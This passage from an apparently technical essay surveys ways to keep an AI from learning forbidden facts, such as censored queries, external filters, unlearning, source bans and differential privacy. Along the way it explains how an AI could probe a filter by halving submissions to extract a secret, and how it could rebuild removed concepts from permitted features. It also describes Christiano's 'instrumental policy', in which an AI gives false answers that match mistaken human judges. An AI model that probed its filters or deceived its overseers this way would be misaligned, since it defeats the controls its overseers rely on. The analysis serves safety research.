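| She doesn't have cancer | answers no | refuses | answers no |
| Nothing either way | answers "don't know" | (can't happen) | refuses |

Biskup and Weibert prove that the censor for incomplete records refuses no more often than it has to. But it is safe only in the sense that the employer can't be certain an applicant has cancer on record. Suppose that, of 100 applicants, 10 have cancer on record, 85 have a clean record, and 5 have no record. The censor refuses for the 10 with cancer on record and the 5 with no record, so a refusal raises the probability of cancer on record from 10% to 67%. An information-averse AI whose designers care about probabilities needs the stricter version, which refuses in all three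 cases.

The example also protects only one of the answers. Biskup and Weibert contrast it with an applicant's sex, where an employer who mustn't discriminate should not learn whether the applicant is male. A forbidden question is normally of this second type, because the AI isn't supposed to learn the answer, whatever it is.

Sometimes the AI shouldn't even learn that there is an answer. Biskup and Weibert imagine a man named Jim who sneaks off to a football match when he should be doing the housework. He has to hide both the result and the fact that he knows it from his wife, or she will realise where he was. Similarly, if the AI hears that someone has measured the depth of the water in your basement, it knows there is water even without learning the depth.

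### Deciding before looking

A related problem comes up with databases that publish only statistics. In the university lecture slides *Query Auditing*, Shmatikov distinguishes checking old answers for leaks from deciding whether to answer each query as it arrives. A test that works on old answers can fail on live queries, because a refusal also gives the person asking a clue.

Suppose three colleagues, Ann, Ben and Cat, have private salaries, and the database has revealed that the highest of the three is £90,000. Someone then asks for the higher of Ann's and Ben's salaries. If the answer is £90,000, it doesn't reveal anyone's exact salary. If it is £70,000, Cat must earn £90,000. An auditor that looks up the answer and refuses only when it would reveal someone's salary therefore reveals Cat's salary by refusing.

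In 2005 Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim proposed *simulatable auditing* to prevent this. The auditor decides whether to answer a new query without looking at the true answer. It considers every answer consistent with what the user has already heard, and in the simplest version it refuses if any of them would reveal a secret. Here it would refuse even if Ann earned £90,000. The user could have run the same test herself and predicted the refusal, so she learns nothing from it.

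An AI can apply this test to itself. Suppose it puts the probability of a flood at 0.2, its odds may at most double or halve, and it wants to open the file of complaints from your neighbours. A complaint about pump noise has a probability of 0.5 if the basement is flooded and 0.05 if it is dry. The AI can work out both possibilities before opening the file:

- **There is a complaint.** The odds of a flood go up by a factor of 10, which takes the probability to 71%.
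- **There is no complaint.** The odds go down by a factor of 1.9, which takes the probability to about 12%.

The AI has to leave the file closed even though only a complaint would break the limit. If someone let it open the file only when there was no complaint, it would learn of a complaint by finding the file locked. The probability of a complaint is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14, so 86% of the time the AI turns down a file it could have read without breaking the limit.

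The test also needs a model of how complaints depend on floods. This is not a serious problem in the basement example, where the designers only want to keep the AI from learning whether there is a flood. But Kumar and Garrabrant want to exclude models of people, and an AI already needs some model of people to recognise that the required distance between transit stops reveals how far people will walk. Separating questions from answers doesn't help when the ability to work out the answers is itself forbidden.

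### Keeping a secret from yourself

In a database, the user and the censor are separate, and the censor can look up the truth, which risks making its decisions depend on what it finds. An AI that acts as its own censor has no answer to look up, so it can make this mistake only if it has already seen the answer. If it can inspect its own code, it also knows exactly how its censor works. Designers should therefore assume that the AI can draw every meta inference that Biskup and Weibert's users can.

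Refusing carries over quite naturally to such an AI. According to Biskup and Weibert, its main drawback in a database is that the user immediately notices that something is missing, but an AI that does its own refusing would notice this anyway.

Lying carries over badly, and it has difficulties even in a database. Suppose a system must keep an employer from learning that an applicant has cancer or that she has AIDS, and she does have cancer. The employer asks whether she has at least one of the two. "Yes" doesn't reveal which, so the system answers truthfully. The employer then asks whether she has cancer. Answering yes reveals the cancer, but if the system lies and answers no, the employer will conclude that she has AIDS. In *Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases*, Biskup and Weibert (2005) call a case where every available answer is harmful a "hopeless situation". The system can avoid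 this by treating more statements as harmful from the start, including the statement that she has at least one of the two diseases, or by refusing to answer when no lie is safe. In their method that combines lying and refusal, if the system would refuse a query for one possible true answer, it refuses for all of them.

Lying to an information-averse AI would mean planting a false belief in it. Suppose its designers make it believe that your basement is dry when it is flooded. It will forecast an electricity bill that is too low, and when the real bill arrives, it may decide that the meter is broken. The designers then need to lie about the meter too. The AI may also do more damage than one that knows it doesn't know whether the basement is flooded, for example by telling you there's no need to call a plumber.

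The AI can't give itself such a false belief. If it chose the false answer because it knew the true one, it would already know the secret. If it chose "dry" without checking, it would know that it had made the answer up. It could still use a made-up answer as a placeholder, such as by planning as though the chance of a flood were always 0.2. This is more honest than a lie, and close to one of Yudkowsky's restricted models.

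### Specifications that give away their secrets

A detailed list of forbidden questions can itself be a clue. Shumailov and colleagues point out that a model's refusal to explain how to synthesise a particular chemical can help a malicious user work out which chemicals are worth pursuing. An AI could make the same inference from its own list of prohibitions.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 compounds are useful for making a nerve agent. A list that forbids the AI from learning about just those 10 reveals which ones they are. The designers could hide them among 990 harmless compounds, but any compound on the list would then have a 1% chance of being useful, ten times its chance before the AI saw the list. The list reveals nothing only if it names all 10,000, which would keep the AI from learning much chemistry.

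A broader question, such as "Which compounds can people use to make a nerve agent?", works better because it doesn't name any of the compounds. The AI could apply it by avoiding everything on the toxicity of unfamiliar compounds, but it would then miss a lot of harmless medical knowledge. To miss less, it needs help from something that has the detailed list.

A separate filter could check documents before the AI sees them. Shumailov and colleagues note that a content filter can be part of a model or external to it, and here it must be external. Developers already use classifiers in a similar way to sort training data. An external filter solves the recognition problem because it can contain the answers without the AI ever having them.

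However, the AI can use a careless filter to find out what the filter contains. If a filter blocks any document containing the right combination for the safe, the AI can submit a document listing half of the 10,000 possible combinations. If the document is blocked, the right combination is in that half, and otherwise it is in the other half. The AI can then split the remaining half in the same way, and will have the combination after at most 14 documents, because 2¹⁴ is more than 10,000. To prevent this, the filter's decisions must not depend on the answers it contains. For example, it could block every list of combinations, whether or not the right one is included.

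Even if the filter can't use its answers, it can use detailed knowledge of which documents bear on the question. A chemist can tell that a dull paper on solvents is relevant to nerve agents, and can block it whether or not its results are promising. This still leaks a little information, because the AI can infer from the block that solvents matter. The designers can reduce the leak by having the filter remove documents silently, before the AI knows they exist.

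The filter also has to recognise harmful combinations of harmless documents. Shumailov and colleagues warn that what a model can infer from benign knowledge isn't always obvious, and that whoever forbids knowledge has to foresee its harmful uses. A simple filter will miss connections that a clever AI can see, but one clever enough to find them all would itself be an AI with the forbidden knowledge.

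### Noticing the gap

If designers silently remove a topic from an AI's thinking, the AI may notice the gap. The forum post *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* describes a hypothetical AI whose designers have stopped it from thinking about distant superintelligences. The AI reads a science fiction story about a mysterious intruder whose signals may come from outside Earth. The story reminds the AI of its own situation, and it finds a strange block whenever it tries to think about distant superintelligences in relation to its values. It infers that its creators probably put the block there to protect it from those superintelligences.

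The post gives only one scenario, acknowledges obvious valid objections to generalising from it, and accepts that such an exclusion is logically possible. The scenario also depends on the AI being able to notice the block, and an AI that never became interested in the subject might never run into it. But the inference itself is ordinary. An AI with detailed records of every basement on a street except one wouldn't need to be very clever to suspect that someone had removed the missing record on purpose.

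What the AI learns from finding the gap depends on why the gap is there. If the designers exclude your basement for reasons unrelated to its condition, the AI learns only that the question is forbidden. If they tell it about the exclusion from the start, it will expect the gap and learn nothing from finding it.

It's different if you asked for the exclusion yourself. Suppose people with flooded basements ask for an exclusion three times as often as people with dry basements, perhaps because they don't want their insurers to find out. An AI that put the probability of a flood at 20% should raise it to 43% when it learns of your request. Telling the AI openly about the exclusion doesn't help here, because the exclusion is the clue. The decision to forbid a question has to be as independent of the answer as the decision to block a letter. The designers could do this by excluding every basement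 on the street, whether or not the owner asked, but then the AI would also learn nothing about the basements whose owners didn't mind it knowing.

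## What happens to the boundary when the AI changes its concepts?

Designers have to write a ban using some set of concepts, which the AI may later abandon. Suppose they forbid an AI to model what people believe and want. At first the AI's ontology includes beliefs and desires, so it can tell which models the ban rules out. Later it switches to an ontology that contains only neurons and the signals between them. Its models of people no longer contain beliefs or desires, but they predict everything the forbidden models would have predicted, such as which flaws an auditor will miss.

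After an ontology shift like this, the AI may find nothing in its new models that corresponds to beliefs and desires, and conclude that nothing is forbidden any more. The ban can also expand to cover nearly everything, because a person's desires depend on her neurons, which respond to what she eats, the weather and the bus timetable. An AI that treated everything connected with desires as forbidden could hardly model anything that people come into contact with.

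An AI that is free to choose any counterpart will run into the second problem. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a proof by Sutter and colleagues that you can find almost any algorithm in a neural network if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated. By that standard, an AI that only schedules buses also contains a model of what the passengers want, because some elaborate translation would turn its internal signals into one. The paper accepts such translations as a minimal sense in which a network carries out an algorithm, but doesn't claim that they all explain what the network does. Anyone writing a ban therefore has to limit how complicated the translation can be, and that limit affects how much the ban covers.

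### De Blanc's procedure for goals

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes the same difficulty for goals. Suppose an AI's goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, and it defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, its new ontology may not contain atoms. It would then be in an ontological crisis, unable to tell which states of the world meet its goal.

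The procedure he proposed works on simple models with a limited number of hidden states. At each step the AI acts, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the AI makes an observation that depends on that state. The old and new models share the same actions and observations but have different states. The procedure goes like this:

1. Pick a map φ that gives each new state a probability distribution over the old states. A new state might correspond half to one old state and half to another.
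2. Pick a second map that goes the other way, from old states to new ones.
3. Test the maps by using each model to simulate the other. Start from a new state, translate it into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate the result back. Compare this with what the new model predicts directly. Then do the same in the other direction, and compare the observations that the models predict too.
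4. Add up the mismatches, using a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and search for the pair of maps with the smallest total.
5. Give each new state *t* the average utility of the old states *s* that it corresponds to:

U_new(t) = Σₛ φ(s | t) × U_old(s).

He tried this on an AI whose model of the world is a corridor of four squares and whose goal is to stand at the right end. It can detect only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its model is then replaced with one in which the corridor has five squares. The best map matched the ends with the ends and split the center square of the new corridor almost evenly between the two old middle squares (0.503 and 0.496). The right end kept its utility of 1 and every other square got 0, so the AI still goes to the right end, as most people would expect.

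The procedure has no rule for choosing between maps that fit about equally well. In the corridor example, the search got stuck on several different solutions, so de Blanc took the best of ten runs. He calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. It also doesn't cover an AI that gets new sensors.

Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of what the AI observes, because its observations stay the same when its concepts change. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world rather than the AI's sensor readings. A ban defined this way would also be weak, because an AI that may never look through the basement window can still infer a flood from your electricity bill.

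### What changes when the procedure carries a ban

Suppose the forbidden question is whether your basement is flooded. The AI's old model has four states, which are deep water, shallow water, damp and dry. The first two count as flooded and the others don't. Its new model also tracks the moisture in the floor and walls, and has six states:

| New state | Corresponds to | Share that counts as flooded |
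|---|---|---|
| A: water above the sockets | deep water | 1 |
| B: water up to the knee | deep water | 1 |
| C: water just over the floor | shallow water | 1 |
| D: soaked floor with a film of water | half shallow water, half damp | ½ |
| E: damp walls | damp | 0 |
| F: dry throughout | dry | 0 |

If the AI's goal is to prevent floods, averaging works well enough. If a flood has a utility of −10, then D, the unclear case, gets −5. The AI can avoid D by aiming for F, because it needs to find only one clearly good state. But a ban has to deal with every state the AI might learn about, including D.

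We could try averaging here as well. If the six states are equally likely, the probability of a flood is (1 + 1 + 1 + ½)/6, or 58%. If the AI then learns that the basement is in state D, the probability drops to 50% and the odds fall from 1.4 to 1.0. That is well within a tolerance that lets the odds double or halve, even though the AI now knows exactly which state the basement is in.

A second AI knows only that the basement is in either A or F, with each equally likely. Like the first AI, it gives a flood a probability of 50%, but it doesn't know whether the basement is dry or has water above the sockets. Averaging treats the two AIs as equally ignorant, even though the first has all the information there is and gives 50% only because the word "flooded" doesn't settle its case.

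The designers could rule that D counts as flooded, or that it doesn't, but either choice is arbitrary. A more cautious rule is to enforce both versions of the ban. The AI is then forbidden to learn whether the state is one of A to D, or whether it is one of A to C. Learning that the basement is in state D would break both versions. However, each unclear state doubles the number of versions to enforce.

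Suppose the new ontology is so different that every new state corresponds half to "flooded" and half to "not flooded". With averaging, the probability of a flood stays at 50% whatever the AI learns, so the ban has no effect. Under the cautious rule with no leakage allowed, the AI can't learn anything that changes the states' relative probabilities, so the ban forbids learning anything about the basement. The same map can therefore produce either of the failures described at the start, depending on the rule for unclear cases.

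The best map may also blur the forbidden distinction if that distinction makes little difference to the old model's predictions, because the procedure looks for the map that preserves those predictions overall. In the corridor, the blurred squares were ones that look identical to the AI. Designers could give extra weight to the forbidden distinction when adding up the mismatches, but they would have to choose the weight.

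The AI may also be unable to do the translation itself. It can work out which new states count as flooded without learning whether your basement is flooded. But if the ban covers models of beliefs and desires, testing the maps means using those models to predict what people will do. De Blanc imagines programmers translating a goal into a family of possible ontologies before they switch the AI on. Doing the same for a ban would solve the problem if the programmers could foresee every ontology the AI might adopt.

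### Concepts that come apart

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, studied a milder kind of change that he calls *model splintering*. The AI keeps its old concepts but learns to make finer distinctions, and a rule that used to be clear becomes ambiguous. He gives the example of honour, which once seemed to be a single thing but which people now separate into reputation, integrity, chastity, noble rank and several other ideas.

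In his framework, a model consists of some features, the environments it applies to, and probabilities that link the features. A refined model covers the same environments with more features or better predictions. A map q takes each refined environment *e* back to the old one by ignoring the extra detail. A rule R written for the old model has a valid translation R* if

R*(e) = R(q(e))

for every environment that the old model covered. Usually many translations meet this condition, because it says nothing about new environments. The rule has splintered if the simple, natural translations disagree about those.

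Suppose the designers forbid the AI to learn what people want, and everyone in its training data says they want the things they later buy. The data would fit either a ban on learning what people say they want or a ban on learning what they choose. Then the AI meets a smoker who says she wants to quit but buys cigarettes every day, and it has to decide which of these facts about her it may learn.

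The translations have to be natural because otherwise every rule would splinter at once. For example, the rule "what people choose, except on Tuesdays in 2031" also fits the training data. Armstrong would rule it out as too complicated, but his definition relies on words like "simply" that he admits are imprecise.

Armstrong also found that a chain of natural translations can go wrong even when each one looks fine. For example, an AI that tracks only speech might decide that "wants" refers to what people say. When it later starts to track purchases as well, the rule seems to be clearly about speech. If the AI had gone back to the original training data, it would have seen that the rule could equally have been about purchases. Armstrong therefore recommends comparing each new model with the original one, much as an AI should measure leakage from its original probabilities.

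When a goal splinters, Armstrong wants the AI to become more cautious and ask people what they meant. For broad aims such as avoiding slavery, he suggests that the AI come close to satisfying all the natural translations at once, and be stricter the more the world differs from its training. This resembles the cautious rule for state D.

His approach suits goals better than bans because it depends on somebody noticing the ambiguity in time. Designers can correct a badly translated goal later, but the AI may already know the forbidden answer by the time they correct a ban. An AI would therefore have to check for splintering before it uses a new model to draw conclusions about the forbidden subject.

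### Variables that every good model contains

Some variables can't disappear in an ontology shift. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem about when one agent can be sure that its concepts have a counterpart in another agent's. They use latent variables, which are quantities that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. To apply the theorem to a ban, let L be the forbidden variable as the designers understand it, and let M be whatever variable the AI uses. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world that both can observe. The theorem has three conditions:

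- **Agreement:** the designers' model and the AI's model give the same probabilities for X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation:** L explains the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so that once you know L, seeing X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. The same is true of M.
- **Redundancy:** you can work out L from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call L a natural latent if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The temperature of a gas that has settled in a closed container is an example. You can measure it in any small region of the gas, and once you know it, the motion of the molecules in one region gives you almost no information about their motion in a distant one.

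If agreement and mediation hold, the designers can be sure that L is a function of M, whatever M the AI uses, if and only if L is also redundant. L being a function of M means that anyone who knew the value of M could in principle work out the value of L.

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* describes a mediating variable M as one that contains essentially all the information that two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, have in common. If L can be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, then L is part of this common information, so M must contain it. This condition is also necessary, because the AI could use X₁ itself or X₂ itself as M, and either trivially explains the connection between them. L is a function of M in both cases only if it can be worked out from each part alone.

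The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of flipping a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The second batch almost always shows which side was more common in the first, leaving an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty. By the theorem, someone who knows the coin's bias then has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the first batch. A pure guess would have 1 bit of uncertainty, and 0.12 bits corresponds to being about 98% sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question.

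Suppose we replace the coin with an auditor who accepts or rejects designs, and the AI isn't allowed to know whether she accepts most of them. If her decisions resemble coin flips, any variable that fully explains why her two batches of decisions look alike will almost settle the forbidden question. This is true whether the AI calls the variable leniency or describes it as a pattern of firing in her brain.

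Wentworth and Lorell wrote about communication between minds and about scientific concepts that survive a change of theory. They didn't discuss bans, but their conditions suggest which forbidden categories would survive an ontology shift:

- **Lasting physical states** do well. Two photographs from opposite corners of your basement would each show a flood. They also have the furniture and lighting in common, so the flood alone doesn't explain the whole connection between them. This doesn't matter for the ban, because the forbidden variable only has to be redundant as long as the AI's own variable mediates.
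- **Stable traits of people**, such as the auditor's leniency or a liking for coffee, also do fairly well, because they show up in many separate choices. A passing thought that leaves a trace in only one place fails redundancy.
- **Weapons** are mixed. Two laboratories can each measure how toxic a compound is. But whether it would make a useful weapon also depends on its cost, how well it keeps, and what people want to do with it. Toxicity tests don't reveal these.
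- **Mathematical facts** gain nothing. The answer to whether 333 is prime never varies, so it is trivially a function of every variable, including the weather.

The forbidden variables most likely to survive an ontology shift are also among the hardest to keep from an AI. These variables are redundant, meaning each shows up in at least two separate parts of the world, so hiding one part does little to conceal the variable. An AI that fully explains the connection between those parts already has the forbidden information. To avoid learning it, the AI would have to leave some of the connection unexplained, perhaps by using a restricted model class, and accept worse predictions.

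The theorem also doesn't show how to find the counterpart. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which variables. An inspector would likewise have to work out which of the AI's internal signals refer to which variables. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes related work by Richens, Everitt and Abel. They proved that a sufficiently general goal-directed agent must contain an accurate model of its environment, and that an algorithm can extract this model from the agent's behaviour. But the extracted model wouldn't necessarily use the inspector's concepts. The survey calls natural latents a first answer to this problem and mentions another approach, Eisenstat's condensation.

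Even if the inspector finds the counterpart, it may not amount to knowledge. An AI that stores the first photograph without interpreting it has a variable from which someone could work out whether there is a flood, as they could from the encrypted photograph in the earlier example.

The agreement condition may be the hardest to satisfy, since an AI usually changes its ontology to make *better* predictions. Designers can deal with this by defining the category through things that the old model already predicts correctly. For example, switching from beliefs to neurons shouldn't change the forecast of whether a regular customer will order coffee. The designers would then have a counterpart for her liking for coffee, but not for any mental state that only the new model can detect.

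There is also some evidence, but no guarantee, that different AI systems arrive at similar concepts. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) reports that most results find some convergence between models trained for similar tasks, though it is unclear how far this goes. Even strong convergence among today's models would be only weak evidence about a future AI that reasons very differently.

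### Putting a removed concept back together

An AI doesn't need a new ontology to get round a ban, because it can define a forbidden concept in terms of permitted ones. This is the main lesson of the tiger example from Shumailov and colleagues. They start with six basic features, which are *ear*, *eye*, *tail*, *big*, *striped* and *gallops*, and define three animals:

- a cat has ears, eyes and a tail;
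- a tiger is a cat that is big and striped;
- a zebra is big and striped, and gallops.

Removing the concept of a tiger from a model leaves every feature in its definition in place, so a user can restore the concept in a prompt without changing the model's weights. Shumailov and colleagues call this *ununlearning*. They think the same could happen with a bomb if someone describes it under a different name to a model that still knows enough chemistry.

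Their argument applies even to exact unlearning, the most complete form of removal, which produces a model equivalent to one that never saw the unwanted data. A model that has never seen a tiger can still understand a description of one, so it can still do what the developers wanted to prevent. They conclude that developers also have to filter the model's inputs and outputs for as long as it is in use. They expect filtering to have limits too, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context.

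One of them, Eleni Triantafillou, has since co-written *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026), which points out that researchers use "unlearning" for two different kinds of removal. Suppose a model has seen thousands of pictures of tigers, and its developers pick out 50 of them to specify what to remove. *Untraining* should give the model that would have resulted from training without those 50. It would still recognise tigers, probably including the ones in the 50 pictures. *Unlearning*, in the paper's stricter sense, should give the model that would have resulted from training without any tigers at all.

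This helps developers say what they want, but it doesn't answer the tiger argument, because the standard is still a model that never saw a tiger. Triantafillou and colleagues explicitly leave the limits of removal out of their discussion. They also note that their definition needs a clear set of examples to remove, and that general abilities such as detecting edges in pictures may not have one. *Striped* seems to have the same problem, since a model can learn it from zebras, shirts, flags and many other things.

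Whether a real model can put a concept back together is partly a question for experiments. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, trained three language models to unlearn 20 well-known algorithms, one at a time. One was Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. They then set the models programming problems that call for the missing algorithm and let them test their code and revise it. For each algorithm, a model got 128 attempts with no hint, 128 with a general hint, and 128 with a step-by-step description. The table gives the number of algorithms that each model recovered at least once:

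| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 10 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 11 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The last column is closest to the tiger example because the user supplies the definition. It strongly supports Shumailov and colleagues. With no hint or a general one, Gemma never recovered Strassen's fast method for multiplying matrices, but with the full description it succeeded in 88% of attempts. However, even with the full description, no model succeeded in more than 19% of attempts at Hierholzer's algorithm, which finds a route that uses every link in a network exactly once.

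The first column shows what the models could recover without a hint, which matters more for an AI that is supposed to avoid working something out. Without a hint, all three models failed every time on 9 of the 20 algorithms, mostly the harder ones. The unlearning was incomplete, so some of the successes may have come from memory instead of invention. But the models had only 4 to 12 billion parameters, so their failures don't show that a larger model would fail.

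Zhao and colleagues also tried leaving a model's knowledge intact and only preventing it from writing the algorithm's name, which lowered the recovery rate by 19–39%. These models seem to depend on familiar names to retrieve what they have learned, so redescribing a concept is harder for them than the tiger example suggests. Banning words therefore has more effect than you might expect, though it is still a poor substitute for banning knowledge.

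*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposed a similar test to find out whether AI can make real discoveries. Researchers remove a result from a model, together with everything that would reveal it, then see whether the model can derive it again from permitted axioms. Rederiving the result counts as passing the test, but for the designers of a ban it would mean that the ban had failed.

In other experiments, some unlearned models couldn't use a removed fact even when somebody told it to them. In an example from *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025), a model has to explain how growing up in Karachi influenced the writer Hina Ameen. After one standard unlearning method, the model placed her childhood in Tokyo, and after another it produced a string of meaningless letters. The paper treats this as a defect and describes a way to train models to use removed facts again when a user supplies them.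 That is sensible if the facts were removed to protect privacy or copyright, but it would defeat the purpose if they were part of a recipe for a weapon.

Heavy unlearning damaged one of the models that Xu and colleagues tested, and five worked examples in the prompt then raised its accuracy on the unwanted material from zero to only 0.01%. Less drastic unlearning seems easier to reverse by conversation. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) used unlearning to create artificial students, which an AI coach then taught through several rounds of dialogue. The students recovered part of what they had lost, but stayed further behind the original model when 30–50% of the material had been unlearned.

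None of these results shows how to stop a capable, undamaged model from understanding a description of a tiger. Aversion has one advantage over removal here. If the ban covers a subject in Lewis's sense, banning "Is this animal a tiger?" automatically bans "Is this animal a big striped cat?", because both questions sort the possible worlds in the same way. But the AI still has to recognise that the questions are the same, and there are many possible descriptions. Six yes-or-no features allow 64 combinations, and 30 allow more than a billion. A user can also avoid the listed features altogether and ask about the kind of animal Shere Khan is in *The Jungle Book*.

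## Can the boundary be drawn around sources, models or uses instead of facts?

An AI that must avoid a forbidden question has to recognise it however it is described, whether a user asks about a tiger or a big striped cat. Designers could try to avoid this problem by replacing forbidden facts in the specification with limits on where the AI's information comes from, how much any one record can affect it, which models it may use for a subject, or what its decisions may depend on.

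### Banning a source

A rule such as "The AI gets no data from the basement camera" is easy to write and easy to check, since an engineer only has to trace the wires. But it only blocks data that comes directly from the camera, so the AI may still learn that the basement flooded from another source, such as the electricity bill.

The designers could widen the ban to cover everything the basement affects. A flood makes the pump run and the pump raises the bill, so the AI would lose the pump data and the bill. It would keep the weather report, because floods don't cause rain. But heavy rain makes a flood more likely, so even the wider ban would let some clues through. If the source is people in general, the wider ban would exclude nearly everything anyone has made or written.

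Paul Christiano considered a ban on information about people in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021). An AI trained to answer questions could learn to answer honestly, or it could learn to predict what a person would say, which he calls the instrumental policy. The two policies earn similar rewards when the people judging the answers are right, but the instrumental policy gives false answers when those people would be mistaken. Christiano asked whether honesty would be easier for an AI to learn if it knew little about people or about its own training.

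He found two indirect paths from people to the AI:

- **Things people have made.** The way a library arranges its shelves shows which subjects people think belong together. An AI that has learned this can reuse it to predict their answers.
- **The training itself.** Suppose people say the basement is dry whenever the camera shows a dry floor, even when there is water under the boards. After enough of these answers, the AI can infer that people judge by the camera. The designers can't hide the answers, because the AI trains on them.

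Christiano thought moderate leakage might be fine, but it would make him quite uncomfortable. He also worried more broadly about "security through obscurity", which here means relying on a fixed set of facts to stay hidden from an increasingly sophisticated system. He was more hopeful about adding other AI systems to the training process to make it too complex to predict. He compared this to hiding a secret key, which, unlike human psychology, can be picked at random and changed if it gets out.

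He concluded that hiding information probably isn't a good way to avoid the instrumental policy. He preferred methods that would work even if the AI understood people well. But he granted that hiding information defeats his particular arguments that the problem is hard, and said he might come back to it if everything else failed.

It is also hard to test whether such a ban has worked. The designers could train a second AI, an adversary, to extract facts about people from the first AI's internal signals, and penalise the first AI whenever the adversary succeeds. But an adversary that already knows about people can answer correctly without the signals, and one with little knowledge or computing power may miss what the first AI has disguised. In a comment on the proposal, Christiano pointed out that measuring mutual information would require rerunning the training in many worlds where humans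 are different, which nobody can do. A ban on facts about your basement is easier to test, because there are many basements in different states and the adversary can practise on other people's without finding out about yours.

A source ban also doesn't stop an AI from working out forbidden facts by reasoning. *Failures of throttling logical information* describes an AI with enough computing power to simulate universes until it finds one containing the programmer it is talking to. No real AI could do this, but a less powerful one could still make up for missing data by thinking harder about the data it has.

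### Limiting the effect of one record

Since a useful database can't keep people from learning new things about an individual, Dwork and others proposed a weaker promise, called differential privacy. It compares what happens when a database includes a particular record with what happens when it doesn't. Let M be a procedure that turns a database into some output, such as a table of statistics or a trained AI. M is ε-differentially private if

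Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every set of outputs S and every two databases D and D′ that differ by one record.

If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including a record can multiply or divide the probability of any outcome by at most about 1.105. Suppose an insurer has a 40% chance of refusing you cover if it uses statistics that leave out your record. With your record included, the chance is between 36.2% and 44.2%.

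The procedure has to involve chance. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) explains why. If a procedure without randomness gives different outputs for two databases, then the output must change at some step as you turn one database into the other, one record at a time. Anyone who knows all the other records can then tell from the output which version of that record the database contains.

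One of their examples is an old survey method for embarrassing questions, which we can apply to flooded basements. Each householder tosses a coin and tells the truth if it lands tails. If it lands heads, she tosses again and says "flooded" for heads and "dry" for tails. A household with a flood says "flooded" with probability ¾, and one without says it with probability ¼. A household's answer can therefore multiply or divide an AI's odds that it had a flood by at most 3, an ε of about 1.1.

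The AI can still estimate the share of basements that flooded across the whole town. If that share is p, the expected share of "flooded" answers is ¼ + p/2. So if 400 of 1,000 households say "flooded", the AI can estimate that p is 0.3.

In *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, Dwork (2011) gives an example of a harm that differential privacy deliberately doesn't prevent. Mary smokes, and a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Her insurer raises her premiums, but it would have done so whether or not the study included her, so differential privacy doesn't count the insurer's new knowledge as a leak. A rule that prevented this harm would also have prevented the discovery, which Dwork notes may help Mary by leading her to join a programme to stop smoking.

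An AI might learn from your neighbours' records that every basement on the street floods after heavy rain. If the weather report then shows heavy rain, it can infer that yours is flooded. That inference breaks a ban on learning whether your basement is flooded, but it is consistent with differential privacy.

This guarantee is weaker, but it holds regardless of what else the AI knows or how hard it thinks. Any conclusion the AI draws from an output corresponds to the set of outputs that would have led to it, and the definition covers every set of outputs. Dwork and Roth say that an analyst can't increase the privacy loss by sitting in a corner and thinking. But the guarantee covers only the effect of the record. As the oral exam showed, other people's records can reveal a secret when the records are connected.

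### Why this doesn't work for psychology

The guarantee weakens as the protected group grows. If one record has a guarantee of ε, a group of k records has a guarantee of kε. With an ε of 0.1, ten records can together change a probability by a factor of 2.7, and 100 records by a factor of about 22,000.

Knowledge of psychology is spread over far more than 100 records. An AI could satisfy differential privacy for every person in its data and still learn how people reason, what persuades them and what they overlook. Removing any one person's data would hardly change these conclusions, so the definition permits them.

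The designers could instead treat everything about people as a single record. Training would then have to produce nearly the same AI with or without that record, so the AI could learn almost nothing from it. This amounts to a source ban with added noise, and it has the same problem with indirect paths.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) describes a Google language model with 1 billion parameters, trained using differential privacy with an ε of at most 2 and a tiny additional allowance for failure. The protection applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model essentially doesn't learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, but it can generally supply a fact if many sequences contain relevant information. The protection also weakens the model, which performs about as well as unprotected models from roughly five years earlier.

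Google tested VaultGemma by giving it 50 tokens from a training document and checking whether it produced the next 50, and found no detectable memorisation. Diwan, Wang and Alabi ran a similar test in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, using 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of the endings exactly, compared with 10.7% for Llama-3.2-1B, an unprotected model of about the same size.

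The two results are compatible. With five copies and an ε of 2, the combined ε is 10, which allows a factor of about 22,000. Diwan and colleagues couldn't check VaultGemma's training data, so nobody outside Google knows how many copies it contained. But a weapon recipe copied to a few websites would get little protection from a guarantee for single sequences.

### Listing the models an AI may use

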